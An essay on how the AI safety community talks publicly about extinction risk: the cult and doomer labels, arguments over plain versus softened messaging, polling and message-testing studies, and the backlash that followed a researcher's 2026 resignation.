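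Doctors can talk calmly about fatal diseases without their patients concluding that they doubt the diagnosis, but doctors don't create the diseases they treat. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, Dellinger (2026) reacted to Christiano's lecture by wondering why such people "are continuing to build the death machine". A different tone would not answer that question, because it is about conduct. Christiano (2026) had tried to answer it two months earlier in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. Readers can assess that reason even if it doesn't convince them.

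Wilkins asked why researchers who believe all this don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". John Sherman, a former television producer, lost a job for saying something similar. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired him as Director of Public Engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the labs and burning them down. The Center said this did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people who learned of the risk would reasonably want to shut AI down.

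On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Within 48 hours, police had also arrested two people over shots fired at the same house, and neither had any reported connection to the first suspect. Many people outside the AI world cheered the firebombing on social media. Anger at AI executives doesn't depend on talk of extinction, though such talk may give an angry person a reason to act.

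One response would be to stop talking about extinction in public. Transformer argues against this, noting that climate activists have described existential stakes for decades without the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It also argues that political organising gives people a better outlet for their anger. The climate comparison is reassuring but imperfect. Blame for climate change is spread across a great many companies, governments and drivers, and the harm builds up over decades, whereas the warning about AI is that a handful of companies, run by famous people, may kill everyone within years. The comparison also defends only the warning, not Sherman's wording. A campaigner can say that AI may kill everyone without recommending arson, and leaving out that recommendation matters for more than appearances, because somebody might act on it.

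### Reasons

In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign to inform the public about extinction risk, with a video for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but doubted that the video would convince anyone new to the subject. The video does not define superintelligence, which viewers may confuse with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. It says that superintelligence threatens everything we love, but does not explain why. Most people already think human extinction would be bad, so appealing to that feeling does not change their minds. They need to hear how the technology could cause extinction.

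Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea from *The Terminator*, and that many respond better when an emotional appeal comes before the arguments. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, since silence suggests that very few people care. rcc did not object to emotional appeals, but doubted that the average person connects the Terminator with AI as they know it, which is mostly bad helpdesk chatbots. Nobody in the exchange had data on how viewers reacted. Herd's defence of the advert does contain the explanation rcc found missing, and it is short enough for a cinema advert: companies are building something smarter than us that doesn't always do what we want.

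People also expect a cult to announce that the end is coming without giving reasons. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* notes that climate campaigners such as Al Gore appealed to reason as well as fear, and argues that anyone who wants new state powers over AI must show that catastrophe is "plausible rather than merely imaginable".

Giving reasons also means being open about how strong they are. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible, but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely and expresses concern that MIRI's overconfidence has damaged the issue's credibility. Yudkowsky would misstate his view if he quoted a lower number, but he could follow this advice by saying which steps of his argument other researchers dispute.

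The nine experts who complained about theory wanted testable claims. Krueger suggested giving policymakers more specific accounts of how things could go wrong, along with demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports a similar view from security experts, who argue that incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Those incidents are good evidence that AI systems need watching, but because everyone survived them, they are much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. A campaigner who starts with them still has to argue for the risk of extinction.

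### Messengers and topics

Peter Hurford, an effective altruist, wrote the best-known advice on seeming normal in a 2014 LessWrong post about "weirdness points". Hurford argued that people will put up with only so much oddness from one person, so you should save it for the cause that matters most, look presentable and play down your other unusual opinions. Someone briefing a senator about AI, for example, should probably not bring up cryonics. But in AI safety the oddest belief is usually the one the speaker came to explain, and looking presentable won't make up for it. A movement that hides its other odd beliefs to seem respectable also invites the complaint critics make about Scientology, that it keeps its strangest doctrines from newcomers until they are committed.

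Transformer advises changing who speaks about AI safety and what they talk about. Its reporter watched a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, where between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, carried signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". The article calls for a coalition with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, their children and data centres, because the public ranks these concerns above extinction. Sherman, who now runs his own campaign groups, says that his main concern is existential risk but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to act on AI in any case and thinks the organised groups that turn up will decide what it does.

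Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He fears that a campaign that tries to address everybody's concerns will eventually drop existential risk, and that the demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, may be poor policy. He thinks the field's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He concedes that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everybody else, and says he has no solution to it.

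Leicht's objection matters more for some demands than for others. Rules to protect children from chatbots would do little to prevent a takeover, but safety tests before release and independent audits might help. Adam Gleave, one of the 17 experts, pointed out that people in AI ethics, who work on harms such as racism and the concentration of power, also want these tests and audits. The objection's importance also depends on what new members are allowed to do. Sherman wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people". If these surrogates only repeat the message, the community will look more open without being so. To really open up, it would have to let them change its priorities, and Leicht's fear might then come true.

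Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist whose p(doom) is well over 50%, warned about superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. He had noticed that talk of extinction leaves many people unmoved, so he spent most of his speech on what superintelligence would ruin even if everyone survived: education, work, marriage and religion. He also applied the cult comparison to the industry, saying that AI developers had replaced the Judeo-Christian tradition with a "trendy millenarian cult". Afterwards he reported good questions and plenty of interest from conservative media.

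One effective altruist thought it disrespectful and manipulative for Miller to talk as if he shared the audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering if he did not. Miller answered that he was an agnostic with no objection to modest genetic selection, but that he did oppose replacing humanity with machines. Speakers can choose which of their beliefs to stress without deceiving anyone, as long as they would admit the rest if asked. The talk is harder to reconcile with the advice on inflammatory language, because Miller urged conservatives to treat developers of superintelligence as traitors to their nation and threats to their children.

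### Conduct

The remaining advice is to behave differently, and most of it would be worth following even if it did nothing for the field's image. Two of the 17 experts wanted more contact with universities, where research gets more outside checking than on the community's own forums. Ajeya Cotra thought some researchers, such as those at MIRI, were too secretive. She argued that secrecy is a sign of weak results, because few people with other perspectives have tested them and because researchers with impressive results find it hard to keep quiet. MIRI's reason for secrecy was that publishing could help companies build more capable AI or attract investment to it. This is a fair reason to withhold a method for making AI more powerful, but a poor reason to withhold evidence that AI is dangerous.

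Three of the experts found the community too close to the leading AI companies. Safety researchers who work at these companies may gain if their employer wins the race, and their contracts limit what they can say about it, in some cases for life. Duncan adds that the rationalists' marriages and feuds also extend across the field's organisations. An obvious remedy is for researchers to declare who pays them, what shares they hold and which of the people they evaluate are friends or former colleagues. But declaring an interest doesn't remove it, and few people want to disclose past relationships in a footnote. Coxon gave up his financial interest by resigning two months before his Anthropic shares vested, but Elon Musk still called the whole affair a psy-op.

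In the interviews, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, made the broader criticism that the field raises a lot of money, seeks influence in companies and governments, keeps secrets, recruits high school students and favours believers for jobs and grants. There may be a good reason for each, but to an outsider they look just like a bid for power. Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders could reasonably judge the people who warn about AI the same way.

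Four of the 17 thought too many people in the field defer to a small elite. Alex Turner complained of "hero worship", and Daniel Filan of newcomers who ask for the community-approved way of doing things. Welcoming dissent would help with this but conflict with advice on messaging, since messaging tends to work best when everyone says the same thing. The 17 disagreed about whether alarming language helps, and about campaigning for a pause in AI development, which three opposed and one supported. Airing such disagreements makes the message less clear, but it gives outsiders a reason to doubt that everyone is following a leader.

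## The case for saying it plainly, and how audiences respond

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks the AI safety community's main fault in public is timidity. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with the worry that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, and that this might start in as little as three years.

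Soares advises people who fear AI to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He argues that listeners notice shame, so a speaker who seems embarrassed by a belief teaches them to find it embarrassing. A speaker can still be polite, invite a senator to disagree and never mention p(doom), but Soares objects to naming a milder danger than the one the speaker is worried about.

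One commenter agreed with Soares about shame, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. This is a good objection, since those listeners will probably feel stupid or feel that they are being recruited. Soares replied that nobody should fake certainty. He was complaining that insiders argue so much over whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound unsure about everything, even though people on both sides think the race to superintelligence is reckless. Two engineers can disagree about whether a bridge has a 25% or a 90% chance of collapsing and still both say, without hedging, that nobody should drive over it.

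### Whether softening works

Soares gives SB 1047 as an example of a softened message that failed. In his summary, this California bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk about extinction and to give the bill real force. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians who opposed AI regulation talked about China and about protecting big companies from competition, so they had evidently not understood that the bill was about extinction. Soares also thought the bill's mildness looked "fishy", because people who expect everyone to die would ask for more than an annual report. Wennerberg makes much the same complaint about researchers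 who discuss extinction calmly.

Soares admits that the veto fits either reading. His newer evidence comes from asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He recalls that of the seven national security professionals he approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people he reached through distant connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also endorsed it. Famous strangers rarely answered, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

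So some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt warning. It is harder to tell whether the bluntness won them over, because nobody sent a similar group a gentler book. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public, which suggests they still expected that speaking plainly would hurt them.

Another commenter thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, and doubted that a stricter SB 1047 would have won over anyone who opposed the weaker one. Soares recalled saying at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this could be hindsight. He and his friend therefore seem to have had partly different goals. Someone trying to pass a modest law this year may have good reason to soften the message, but there is much less reason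 to do so when trying to change what people think the problem is.

### Choosing words and hiding beliefs

Softening the warning might be wrong even where it works, because the people who hear it are among those who would die. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, describe people who would like all progress towards AGI to stop but judge this infeasible, and so publicly support something milder while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour call this lying anyway, because it "predictably leads people to believe false things".

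Leahy and Alfour's main example is the responsible scaling policy, a set of rules under which a company keeps building more powerful models but promises certain safeguards. They say that many safety people endorsed these policies far more loudly than they stated their private belief that a saner world would stop building such models. As a result, outsiders kept telling Leahy and Alfour that hardly anyone in the field agreed with them.

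The most upvoted reply on the EA Forum was that hiding a belief may mislead people but is not what most of us mean by lying, and that backing a second-best policy need not mislead anyone. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum's copy of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* added that the post assumes a norm about how open people should be and then calls every breach of it a lie. Alfour was not persuaded, and in *On Lies and Liars* he said the worst reply was that leaving things out cannot be lying, since witnesses must separately swear to tell "the whole truth". The oath supports his case, because courts ask for the whole truth when someone else has to make a decision based on it.

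This suggests that choosing your words becomes concealment when you knowingly leave out something your listener needs for the decision in front of them. It's fine to drop jargon, or to start with jobs because the audience cares about jobs. But if you tell a legislator that scaling policies are a sensible middle course while privately believing that they leave a 10% chance of everyone dying, that is concealment. Being ready to answer honestly if asked isn't enough, because the legislator has no reason to ask. Even the minimum wage example involves some concealment, since a shopkeeper who would accept $15 as a final settlement would like to know that the campaign wants $20 next.

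Some views are hard to put plainly. One commenter, arguing from the position that the risk is about 25%, could not honestly say that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because many ways of stopping it would make things worse. They compared the slogan to Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the Shah's regime. Someone replied that people with this view tend to tell outsiders that stopping is naive, and to leave out that they would stop if they could. A person who admitted doing this resolved to say more consistently that they wished nobody were building the technology. A speaker can say that in one sentence and still add any reservations afterwards.

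People can speak plainly about the danger without condemning those who are causing it. One commenter under Soares's post wanted to call people in the AI industry evil, and the discussion soon turned to Adolf Eichmann. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had pre-ordered Soares's book, said they drew the line at Nazi comparisons.

### What softening does to the speaker

People who soften a warning for long enough may come to believe the soft version, and so may their colleagues. Leahy and Alfour argue that employees copy their leaders, and that each evasion makes the next one more acceptable. They tell readers who feel limited by the Overton window (the range of opinions a society treats as respectable) that "YOU ARE the Overton window". Suppose twenty researchers are privately alarmed but sound moderate in public. Each sees nineteen moderate colleagues and may reasonably conclude that their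 own alarm is eccentric. A commenter on *A Dissent on Honesty* similarly argues that rationalists want an accurate shared picture of the world, and that lying makes it harder for them to build one.

But defence lawyers and diplomats say things for effect throughout their careers and mostly remember what they really think. Public candour can also distort judgement, because someone who has told the world that everyone will die will find it embarrassing to change their mind. One forum user suspected that campaigning for a moratorium had already distorted the community's beliefs by making it neglect the harder question of what a superintelligence should aim for. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. The twenty researchers do have an easy remedy, since they can ask one another anonymously.

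### Bringing in the public

Many people who would speak frankly to an official still hesitate to involve the public. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, disagrees with them in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She writes that some people see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken", but she thinks involving it is not very dangerous. She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules would very often just slow things down. She compares people who worry about a permanent pause to someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

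If the risk is anywhere near 10%, her comparison of the stakes is persuasive. Her view of bad rules is less convincing, because a rule might also move the work to a country or company that takes less care. She does not answer Leicht's fear that a popular movement would drop extinction in favour of other concerns, which could happen even if the public is harmless.

### Experiments and polls

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from ordinary harms. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that blindly believing advocates who say AI could kill us means missing real risks, such as economic destabilisation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, had already tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants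 read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential threat, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only sign that they might came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite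 direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in that study thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that a person who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias or lost jobs. But reading five headlines once is different from seeing years of news coverage, and a legislature can take up fewer issues than a person can worry about. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding, regulation and official agendas are still open questions.

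A campaign also needs people to act. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that they ranked AI as less of a problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in several polls, including Seismic's, about 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and in Seismic's poll 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs. Most people say they worry about losing control of AI when a pollster raises it, but it isn't one of their main concerns.

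That October, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

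This is the best evidence against Soares's advice, at least for mass campaigns, but it has limits. A forced ranking puts some theme last even if every message moves people a little, and participants didn't have to sign anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. Wording matters too, since a single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

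Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war, did shift public opinion, but they reply that its viewers had grown up with Hiroshima and the Second World War. They also suggest that AI safety people are unusual because they can hear that they may die and respond by getting to work. If so, Soares and his friends are poor judges of what will move everyone else.

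The two sets of evidence are compatible. Soares asked for endorsements of a whole book, often from people with some link to him, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked strangers to compare single messages. A book has room for the several steps in an argument for extinction risk. Grace had looked at the arguments themselves in August 2024, when AI Impacts, a research group, published ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, along with polls on which were most compelling. Speakers who have already decided to talk about extinction need to know which arguments are most compelling more than how a message about extinction compares with one about jobs.

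None of these studies tested the words "cult" or "doomer", and apparently no published experiment has. Researchers could easily run one by showing people the same warning with or without a critic's remark that it came from a doomsday cult, then asking whether they believed the warning and what they would do. Until somebody does this, estimates of how much the label harms the community rest on anecdotes, like the one about the brother who was put off by Yudkowsky's "culty" vibes.

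### September 2026

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Hubinger wrote the tweet about a risk above 10% in reply to Coxon, and began it by saying that Coxon was correct.

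Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that Coxon's thread had 173 million views by 25 September. Johnston also cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public had risen more in a week than in the past year. News outlets covered AI risk for weeks, and many lawmakers called for regulation.

Coxon's plain warning reached far more people than any careful report, but it is hard to say how much the plainness mattered, because there is no way to test how a milder resignation post would have done that month. Coxon was an insider who had given up shares to speak, and a senior colleague backed him within a day. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for ways to pace AI development, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the same theme. Any of these could account for part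 of the rise in attention. The Blue Rose figure also doesn't measure belief, and some of the people who noticed AI that week may have concluded that its critics were a cult.

Others may have been impressed by the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, because a technology that could end civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". This is a real problem for a company that issues warnings while preparing to sell shares. The objection is weaker against Coxon, who had left, although Serazio thinks the effect does not depend on intention.

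The backlash came almost at once. Tyler Johnston studied it using AI tools and keyword searches, though he is not a neutral observer, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that scrutinises AI companies. He collected over 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine types. Posts of one type called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law could replace regulation. Each type had been around for a long time (Andreessen made the cult charge in a 2023 essay), and each spiked just after Coxon resigned.

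Johnston found that many of the accounts had links to the White House, to political groups funded by the industry, or to Andreessen's firm. Others had no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as corporate hype. He concludes that the critics could just as well be accused of the concerted campaign they allege. But he searched for attacks, so his count cannot show what share of the reaction was attacks or whether they changed anyone's mind. People who merely dislike the same thing would probably also post similar messages after a famous resignation, without coordinating.

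Coxon would probably have faced the backlash even with milder wording. METR publishes technical evaluations in a measured tone and does not campaign about the end of the world, but the critics still attacked it once its work seemed likely to affect policy, probably because Amodei's essay had drawn attention to it.
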